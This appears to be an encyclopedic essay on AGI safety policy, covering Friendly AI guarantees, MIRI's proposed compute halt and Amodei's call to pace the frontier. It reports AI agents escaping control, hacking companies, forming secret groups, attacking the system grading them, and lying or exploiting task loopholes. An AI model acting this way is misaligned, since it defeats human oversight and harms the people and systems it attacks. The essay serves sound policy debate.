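# Shared Safety Protocols Among AGI Developers When Friendly AI Cannot Be Guaranteed

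## Friendly AI and the question of a fallback

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some stricter definitions require it to match the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A Friendly AI is a general AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and stay so as it grows more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use in 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introduction for general readers, defines it more loosely as an AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole.

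Friendly AI research aims to establish that a system is friendly before it becomes powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal. If the research fails or finishes too late, developers (the companies, laboratories and state projects that build the most capable AI systems) would have to decide what to do without it. One proposal is that they agree to follow shared minimum safety practices. People who worry about AI have argued for more than twenty years over whether such rules could make anyone safer, and whether competitors would follow them.

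### What a guarantee would cover

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "friendly" to describe a system's outward behaviour, whatever its internal design. The term covered any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including one that had improved itself far past the human level. This rules out safeguards that work only while the AI is not very clever or believes something false, since they will fail once it becomes smarter or learns the truth.

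A guarantee is a justified near-certainty that a system is friendly, not just a favourable estimate. It concerns motives more than results. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explained this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell by inspecting the machine that it would win, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions. A developer might likewise know what an AI is trying to do, and how it will rewrite itself, without being able to prove that any particular plan will succeed.

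Self-modification is the main reason the proponents wanted something close to a proof. Yudkowsky and colleagues pictured an AI making a million changes to its own code, none of which could be allowed to have catastrophic effects. If each change carries an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over a million changes, that probability is about 37% if *p* is one in a million, and about 0.005% if *p* is one in a hundred thousand. An error rate that would be excellent in ordinary engineering would therefore make failure almost certain, so the researchers looked for designs in which the risk does not recur with every change. The calculation assumes that the changes are many and their risks independent. The odds would be much better if people checked each new version and could go back to the last good one.

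Testing looked like a poor substitute for a guarantee. An AI with almost any goal has reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, so its good behavior in the laboratory is little evidence of how it will behave after a large gain in power.

Yudkowsky's standard became stricter over time. At the end of the 2001 book, he concedes that nobody can eliminate the risk and asks only that no alternative strategy would do better. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes changing his mind in late 2002, after which the only defensible rule seemed to be "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

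### Four ways for a guarantee to be out of reach

People who call a guaranteed Friendly AI infeasible may mean any of four things, and the choice of fallback depends on which.

Saying that Friendly AI cannot be guaranteed may mean that a guarantee is impossible in principle. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blog essay, doubts that anyone could formally prove a superintelligent system friendly "everywhere and always", and treats containment as the second-best solution. If no such proof is possible, a pause to wait for one would never end. Developers could either never build such systems, or build them and rely permanently on containment, accepting whatever risk remains.

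A guarantee of friendliness may be possible but not achievable in time. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a scenario set in 2040 in which American and European funding agencies have announced a superhuman AI within three years. The project will rely on traditional computer security because techniques for provable safety do not fit its timetable. Delay would help in this case because the missing research can be done, and stopgap rules would have to hold only until it was finished.

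The extra work that friendliness requires is a separate obstacle when developers compete. Yudkowsky expected it to take ordinarily at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI. The exception was a world with so much computing power that developers could breed AIs by trial and selection instead of designing them. Friendliness would then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. An agreement among competitors has the most to offer in this case, because a developer that can't do the extra work alone without falling behind may well be able to do it if its rivals do the same.

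Finally, a developer might have a Friendly AI and be unable to show that it is friendly. An outsider could check, with some effort, whether a project had built in a given design feature, but Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether the programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained to the AI what its goals were for. He compared a law on friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into separate parts). Someone who doesn't understand the idea will produce code that looks modular but probably isn't. Rivals can still make rules about things an outsider can observe, such as computers, test results or the presence of a shutdown mechanism, if they accept that these are stand-ins for friendliness. They could also build the system jointly, so that each has its own staff present.

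Lateness and cost are hard to separate, because competition sets the timetable. A guarantee ten years away is too late for a company whose rival will finish in three, but it might not be too late if both companies agreed to wait.

### Policy, protocol, law and treaty

A shared protocol is a set of safety rules that several developers agree to follow. The same rules can also appear in a company's own policy, a law or a treaty. An early example is the "improvements counter" proposed in *Creating Friendly AI*, which adds one each time a system improves itself. Yudkowsky wanted every self-improving system to have one, whether or not its makers were aiming at general intelligence. If a system normally makes a thousand improvements a day, then reaching 50,000 without a programmer's review would stop further self-improvement and call in the programmers. At 51,000, the system would save its state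 and shut down.

Yudkowsky called this a makeshift measure. It would miss a sudden rise in the quality, rather than the number, of improvements, and a more mature AI might notice the mechanism and refuse to cooperate. But it needed only ordinary programming, and he estimated it gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

A single developer that installs the counter has a policy, which it can drop whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. Developers that promise one another to install it, with agreed thresholds, have a shared protocol. If a legislature requires the counter, the requirement is a law, which courts can enforce and which binds every developer in the territory, including those that never agreed to it. States that promise one another to require it have a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a much more drastic treaty, under which a coalition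 led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. A shared protocol covers more developers than one company's policy, but it has no court or inspectors unless the parties provide them.

The Singularity Institute initially favoured neither law nor treaties. Yudkowsky expected any regulation that Congress adopted to be unworkable, and preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project on its merits. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it would bring.

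### How the question arose

The fallback question is nearly as old as the idea of Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) sets a lower standard for commercial projects, whose researchers might not be free to spend much on safety. It recommends that they build in each structural feature of Friendliness one step before it becomes necessary, and supply the tenth of the content that would provide nine-tenths of the benefit. If a project slowed down to let its safety work catch up, Yudkowsky wanted the slowdown to be short, so that a project that didn't care about safety wouldn't take the lead.

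Two years later, an exchange on a mailing list came close to the present question. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had argued that only a strong public movement, driving government regulation, could make wealthy organisations design AI in everyone's interest. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that he could imagine development rules simple enough for someone who did not really understand intelligence to follow safely, but that such rules might be impossible and he certainly could not write them. He said that no guidelines of his would protect a project whose researchers did not understand enough to have written the same guidelines themselves, so if he is right, a minimum protocol protects only the developers who need it least.

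Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised the objection about time in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both can be right, in which case a careful developer can do nothing useful alone.

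Carl Shulman considered the race between projects rather than a single project. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined the claim that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, as critics said it had with nuclear weapons, and how far the nuclear comparison holds. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) found that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make an agreement both more valuable and harder to enforce. States have more to gain from an agreement on AI because an accident would threaten everybody, while whoever came first would keep the gains. But violations would be harder to detect, because AI research needs skilled people and computers rather than the rare materials and large, recognisable equipment that nuclear weapons require. A state that broke the agreement in secret might also be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out.

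The LessWrong post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* asked bluntly whether anyone was doing anything "besides just rushing to finish Friendly AI". ("FOOM" is the forum's slang for sudden runaway self-improvement.) As a stopgap, the post suggested a limited AI whose only job would be to prevent anything from seizing the world's computing resources until Friendly AI was ready.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published a list of strategic questions in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The questions included how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how hard Friendly AI is, how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly, and whether any "Oracle AI", a confined system that only answers questions, is both safe and feasible. Muehlhauser pointed readers to Shulman's reasons for preferring cooperative control of development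 to other remedies for arms races, and thought the idea needed much more analysis.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Joshua Fox and Sotala, made the plainest early case for a fallback in January 2013. Fox and Sotala would prefer a 40% chance of achieving measures that offer 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, since the expected safety is 16% rather than 10%. They expected projects built on rough, practical methods to beat any project that waited for a theory. They also pointed out that even a proven design would need practical safeguards, because building it would introduce errors and compromises.

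Yudkowsky's reply, posted under the essay, disputed the second 40% estimate. He had seen many safety ideas that their inventors gave a 40% chance of working and that he knew had none, and he thought anyone content with such an estimate would never examine a design closely enough to find the flaw. If the chance is zero, the fallback is worthless, but neither side had a working AGI on which to measure it. Yudkowsky did allow one use for tripwires and outside monitoring, which was that they might reveal an approach was unsafe early enough for its builders to abandon it. He strongly objected to builders patching the fault and carrying on. Any agreement on how developers should respond to an alarming test result therefore has to specify whether they must abandon the approach or may patch it and continue.

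The 2014 LessWrong post *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* went into more practical detail. It argues that the first AGIs will probably be slow, fragile prototypes, closer to the first nuclear reactor than to the first bomb, and that people may have several years to study them under containment. It suggests precautions including human approval of all incoming data, strict control over copies of the source code, staged temptations to catch malevolent behaviour, and a failsafe that freezes the system if its code changes too much too fast. The post concedes that safety gets "a lot harder" once people want to use these systems outside the laboratory, and it says little about whether a rival project would take the same precautions. Shulman and Armstrong had written about rivals without specifying what the rules should be, so considering the two together raises the question of a shared protocol.

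What AGI developers should do if Friendly AI cannot be guaranteed remains unsettled. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Three views now compete. MIRI and its allies hold that only a guarantee is safe enough, and that the development of more dangerous AI should halt until there is one. Others think that developers should agree on minimum practices and a slower pace, and accept the remaining risk. Still others hold that public authorities should set the limits, rather than rival companies. This view is in line with Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), which faulted the Friendly AI theorists for discounting politics.

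## The view that only a guarantee or a halt is safe enough

MIRI spent most of its existence trying to make Friendly AI possible, and now considers that effort a failure. Its researchers expect companies to build AI smarter than people before anyone solves what they call alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. MIRI therefore calls stopping AI development altogether until a solution exists "the only reasonable response".

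MIRI's governance researchers compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one. In the exception, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the world first builds an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long halt. A shared protocol would not be enough, because developers who followed it would still be building superintelligence. Some people outside MIRI reach the same view by ruling out the alternatives. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says every other plan he knows of either puts AIs in charge or is at least as likely to end badly.

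### A fatal mistake with no second attempt

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give MIRI's reasons for expecting an unfriendly superintelligence to be fatal in *The Problem*. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level and will probably lead quickly to systems that substantially surpass people in everything, including science and war. To show how fast machines can overtake people, they cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. They also argue that a system that surpassed people would very probably pursue goals, and that the goals would very probably be wrong. Scher and colleagues add that an AI might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

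The usual reply is that intelligence does not bring that much power. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee on the "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like Lee, who don't. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), the host put a version of this objection to Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, pointing out that the cleverest people do not run the world. Bourgon answered that he counts persuasion and strategy among a superintelligence's abilities, and that the gap he has in mind is closer to that between a person and a mouse than to that between Einstein and the average person.

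That addresses charisma but not the physical world, where experiments and factories take time however clever their designer is. Go is a weak guide here, since its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself millions of times. But an AI could be far from omnipotent and still be able to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues also don't rely on certainty about the danger. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they argue that other industries take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who thinks Lee is 90% likely to be right would still have reason to accept burdensome precautions. Whether those precautions should amount to a halt depends on what less burdensome ones could achieve.

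MIRI expects that nobody could correct a fatal mistake afterwards. In a recent memo, it predicts that rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. The remedy people sometimes suggest, that a company or government simply shut the agent down, might then not work.

The events of 2026 are evidence for both sides. The post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents formed in secret, disappeared and formed again over the summer, and the public learned the full extent only in August. Developers got a second try, so a supporter of minimum practices can say that the industry had its accident early and can learn from it. MIRI can say that people recovered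 only because the agents were too weak to stop them. The episode also counts against trusting developers' existing containment, though it gives some reason to think that smaller failures will come before a fatal one.

### Why success with weaker systems may not carry over

MIRI's case depends most on the claim that safety measures that work on today's AIs may fail on much more capable ones. If so, a developer could pass every test in a shared protocol and still know little about whether a much more capable system is safe. If results did carry over, developers could learn what they needed from systems too weak to kill anyone, and the lack of a second try would matter much less.

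Scher and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that results carry over. An AI's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training process rather than written by engineers. No one can tell from the weights how the AI will act in a situation unlike its training. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still talk models into producing forbidden output, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to prevent this. The harder problems are likely to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

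The best reply is that developers can proceed in small steps. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, their evidence has to hold only across a small gap, and they can look for new faults before taking another step. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China under which companies would approach superintelligence slowly and openly, reaching it in 2040. One of its writers, defending it against a critic, said the plan would give people a "huge amount of time" with AIs of roughly human ability.

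How much this helps depends on how fast AI progresses. Scher and colleagues fear that AIs will take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years, leaving people little time to study each version. If progress is slower, the premise is weaker, although every earlier test would still miss a fault that appears only when an AI could actually seize power.

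### Delay and false assurance

MIRI's supporters conclude from these premises that practices that remove only part of the risk merely postpone the disaster. A simple calculation shows when that is true. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that someone builds a fatal superintelligence, and a chance *g* that researchers find a reliable way to build a safe one, which ends the danger. If both chances are small and constant, humanity survives with a probability of about *g*/(*g* + *h*).

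If *h* is 10% and *g* is 5%, the chance of survival is about 33%, and halving *h* raises it to 50%. The objection describes the case where *g* is zero and halving *h* only doubles the expected wait. But MIRI does not think *g* is zero. In a written statement to the US Senate, Bourgon expressed hope that a large research effort, possibly lasting generations, would eventually solve alignment. Even if *g* is only 2%, halving *h* raises the chance of survival from about 17% to about 29%.

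Scher and colleagues concede this, writing that a pause of around five years "might reduce risk substantially" compared with the present race, though it might not be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-writer of *AI 2040*, makes the same point in favour of his own plan. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

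A stronger objection is that weak measures may create false assurance and so also reduce the effort to find a solution. A government that believes companies are controlling the risk has less reason to fund alignment research or negotiate a halt. In the arithmetic above, a protocol that halves both *h* and *g* leaves the odds of survival unchanged, and one that reduces *g* by a larger proportion than *h* makes them worse. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about overrated safety ideas in his reply to Fox and Sotala.

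The worry also affects how MIRI campaigns. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* defends asking openly for drastic measures, on the grounds that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" will bring about the action needed. MIRI accepts that this may lead policymakers to stop listening for a while.

Nobody has measured how large the false-assurance effect is, and the opposite could happen. Rules that require companies to test their systems and publish the results may produce alarming findings that build support for stricter limits. MIRI seems to accept this, since Scher and colleagues propose to reach their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The objection therefore applies mainly to minimum practices that developers present as sufficient, and much less to practices that everyone understands to be a first step.

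### The halt that MIRI proposes

The agreement that Scher and colleagues want instead would have an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, and would take in as many other countries as possible. Its main limits concern the total computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Training run | Rule |
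|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and must use approved methods |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would cover even new models no larger than some already public in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the computation the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could still use existing AIs and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

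The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 would need about five years to reach the banned level, but less than three weeks to reach the level at which monitoring begins.

Limits on computation would not be enough if researchers kept making AI more efficient, so the agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is unavoidable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research. Countries that broke the agreement, or refused to join and built superintelligence, would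 face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then unspecified "other means" of disrupting their projects.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues do not set exact conditions for ending it, but suggest that the alignment field should first have a years-long record of solving problems, that experts should agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and that there should be strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. People often call proposals of this kind "Plan S", which is the AI Futures Project's label for a shutdown, as opposed to its own Plan A.

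The conditions for ending the halt require much less than a proof of friendliness, and they are hard to reconcile with MIRI's most important premise. During the halt, researchers could build a track record only with AIs weaker than the ones they eventually want to make. If success with weaker systems is no evidence about stronger ones, no such record could justify lifting the halt. If it is some evidence, then tests under a shared protocol also provide some. MIRI can still answer that decades of research without commercial pressure would produce much better evidence than companies can gather in a race. That is a good argument for taking more time, but it does not support the claim that every measure short of a halt is worthless.

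### A halt also needs agreement and checking

Like a shared protocol, a halt requires rivals to agree to it and be able to check on one another, but they have to give up far more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

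A fair comparison therefore has to include the chance that each plan happens, as Fox and Sotala argued in 2013. The milder alternative, Plan A, is also risky. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead, and its writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% risk of extinction as unacceptable, but they give no comparable figure for the risk that remains under their own agreement. Such a figure would have to include the chance that the agreement collapses.

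Technical progress could weaken the agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a single chip could do the work of the 16 permitted ones after about two and a half years. A later analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the fall may be as fast as 60-fold a year, which would shorten the time to about eight months. The research ban is meant to stop this progress, so it matters at least as much as the limit on training.

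The agreement also assumes it will take effect before anyone has an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could do much of AI research by itself. Once such an AI exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing AIs as well as how they train new ones. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien report that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026, so a halt that covers only training may already be too narrow.

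A failed halt could leave the world worse off than before. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* doubts that a deal against all AI progress could last for millennia, and expects the world to face the same choices again when the deal dissolves. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points to a danger in pausing software progress while computing power continues to grow. Under Plan A, computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so progress after a breakdown would be far faster than if the pause had never happened. MIRI's agreement would have the same problem to the extent that chipmaking continued. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which might give other countries a decade's warning of a violation. They chose a more permissive agreement to preserve the use of existing AI.

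While there is no halt to join, a company could stop anyway and tell everyone why, a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigning mainly for companies to stop alone. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. If Scher and colleagues are right that even a national pause would gain only six months, one company stopping alone would directly gain very little time. The main value of stopping would be in persuading governments and other developers to stop as well.

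## The view that developers should agree on minimum practices and a slower pace

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) argues that a developer that cannot guarantee a Friendly AI may still be able to make a friendly one more likely. Goertzel and Pitt, who were working on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, thought a guarantee was out of reach, partly because a proof would need large advances in mathematics, an exact definition of friendliness and perhaps a complete theory of the physical world in which the AI acts. But they denied that the only alternatives were holding AGI back and "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown".

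Goertzel and Pitt's nine ways of improving the odds of friendly AI include teaching an AI ethics in stages, somewhat as people teach children, giving it stable goals, and building a community of AGIs that could correct a member that went wrong. They also wanted an AI's early self-improvement to be slow and involve many people, so that the system would be less likely to change in ways nobody wanted. They admit that nobody can estimate how much these measures would help.

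They still wanted people to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later, because slower development would give ethical theory a better chance of keeping up. Computers and programming tools improve every year, so turning the same ideas into working systems would take longer in 2012 than in 2022. They expected bans to fail because no test separates AGI research from ordinary AI clearly enough for a law and because, as Shulman and Armstrong had also argued, violations would be hard to detect. If many people violated a ban, the first AGI might even be built by people who cared less about ethics.

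Goertzel and Pitt wanted work to start before powerful hardware arrived, but developers now have that hardware, so the argument for an early start mostly no longer applies. A more lasting problem is that they proposed no agreement among developers, so a project that followed all their advice could still be harmed by a rival that ignored it.

### Why the practices have to be shared

Suppose that several developers are building AGI, and that developer *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With five developers, this gives:

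| Risk from each developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five at 2% | 9.6% |
| Five at 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 10% | 11.8% |

The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how little a careful developer can do alone. If one of the five reduces its risk from 2% to 0.5% and the others change nothing, the total falls only from 9.6% to 8.2%. If four adopt strict precautions while the fifth becomes reckless and raises its risk to 10%, the total risk is higher than when all five were at 2%. Even if the four careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 10%.

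Real risks are probably correlated, because developers use similar methods and may share the same hidden flaw. If the risks were perfectly correlated, the overall risk would equal that of the most dangerous developer. Five developers at 2% each would pose a total risk of 2%, and a protocol that reduced each to 0.5% would reduce the total to 0.5%. These totals are smaller than if the risks were independent, but a single developer at 10% would still keep the total at 10%, so there is still a case for including every developer.

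Developers also affect one another's risk. A reckless rival may frighten the other four into cutting their safety work, and if that raises their risk back to 2% each, the total risk rises to 17%. Supporters of a shared protocol therefore usually want a slower pace as well as better safeguards. But a shared protocol could create false assurance if every developer relied on the same test and it missed a fault.

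### The employees' statement

By July 2026, many people inside the companies accepted some version of this reasoning. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

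They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, and pacing it means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked only for the ability to do this, so someone who thought a slowdown unnecessary in 2026 could still sign in good conscience. This probably helped the statement attract so many names.

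Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that nobody would stop alone and that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. The statement is good evidence that people in the race feel its pressure, but it didn't commit their employers to anything. A month later, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* an apparent lull among the leading companies but no formal agreement to slow down. Meanwhile, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, with support from other AI leaders.

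### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) made the fullest argument for this view by the head of a developer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Amodei said it had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, at Anthropic and elsewhere. His second reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, he described agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system grading them. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within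 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incident shows that groups of AI agents can pursue aims their developer never gave them. Amodei's forecast of what a later swarm could do depends on capabilities continuing to grow quickly while the agents' behaviour does not improve. A reader can doubt his timetable and still accept that the faults found in current agents would be much more dangerous in stronger ones.

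When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made "little sense", because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could cheat, manipulate people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study dangerous behaviour directly. He came to believe that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

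If MIRI is right that lessons from today's models may not carry over, researchers could spend the extra years gaining a good understanding of the wrong systems. In his account of 2023, he also considers mainly one use of time. Governments and companies could have used a pause then to build inspection methods and negotiate rules, and three years later the employees complained in their statement that the world still lacked such tools. The argument that better models make better subjects for research will apply again next year, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide when to stop waiting and slow down.

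Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who verify that it follows its safety practices and who report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
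3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as it is possible to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei put them first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check whether it is kept.

One difficulty with the plan is that democracies might not gain much time without China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated that lead at about six months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. A slowdown might lengthen the lead, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to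 learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei's own remedies include blocking the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and protecting the companies' secrets. These measures might extend the lead from six months to a year, but nobody has shown that they would.

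### What the other company heads endorsed

The heads of three rival developers praised the essay within nine hours of its publication. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", though he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Hassabis called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that developers need to pace the frontier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

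Altman's promise was the most concrete of these responses, but it was about access rather than speed. None of the three said how much their companies would slow down, how anyone would measure it, or what they would do if a competitor did not slow down. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" and outside oversight meant. He also suggested a self-interested motive, since publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

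David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The companies have a partial defence, since a firm that slows alone bears the whole disadvantage and removes little of the danger. That defence is weaker for two leading firms that have just publicly agreed with each other. They could gain much more by slowing together, although they might then face the legal obstacles that Amodei had mentioned.

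### Five principles for a law

Two months later Amodei turned from coordination among companies to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five things that a law on frontier AI should contain:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
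| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and let the government block their release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Oblige every frontier company to admit them |
| Speed limit | Prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Control how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

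Risk assessments, tests and evaluators are minimum practices, which a company could in principle adopt without slowing down. The speed limit and the pacing rule are meant to slow progress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that in September Amodei considered two ways to pace the frontier: limiting the computing power companies spend on improving capabilities, or blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. In November he preferred the second, run by a qualified agency, because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. Parekh points out that this rule, combined with the government's power to block training, would come close to requiring a licence to train.

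Amodei wanted legislation because voluntary rules don't bind companies that decline them. He wrote that even if most companies behaved perfectly safely, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. Defection here means breaking shared rules to gain an advantage over those who keep them, as the reckless fifth developer does in the arithmetic above. He still thinks voluntary action can spread good practice. In what he calls a race to the top, a company shows that a safety practice is workable, and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting them.

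Competition for staff might well spread a practice that is visible and easy to adopt. It does less to spread one that makes a company fall behind its rivals, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei himself says in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that a company trying to lead by example also has to stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

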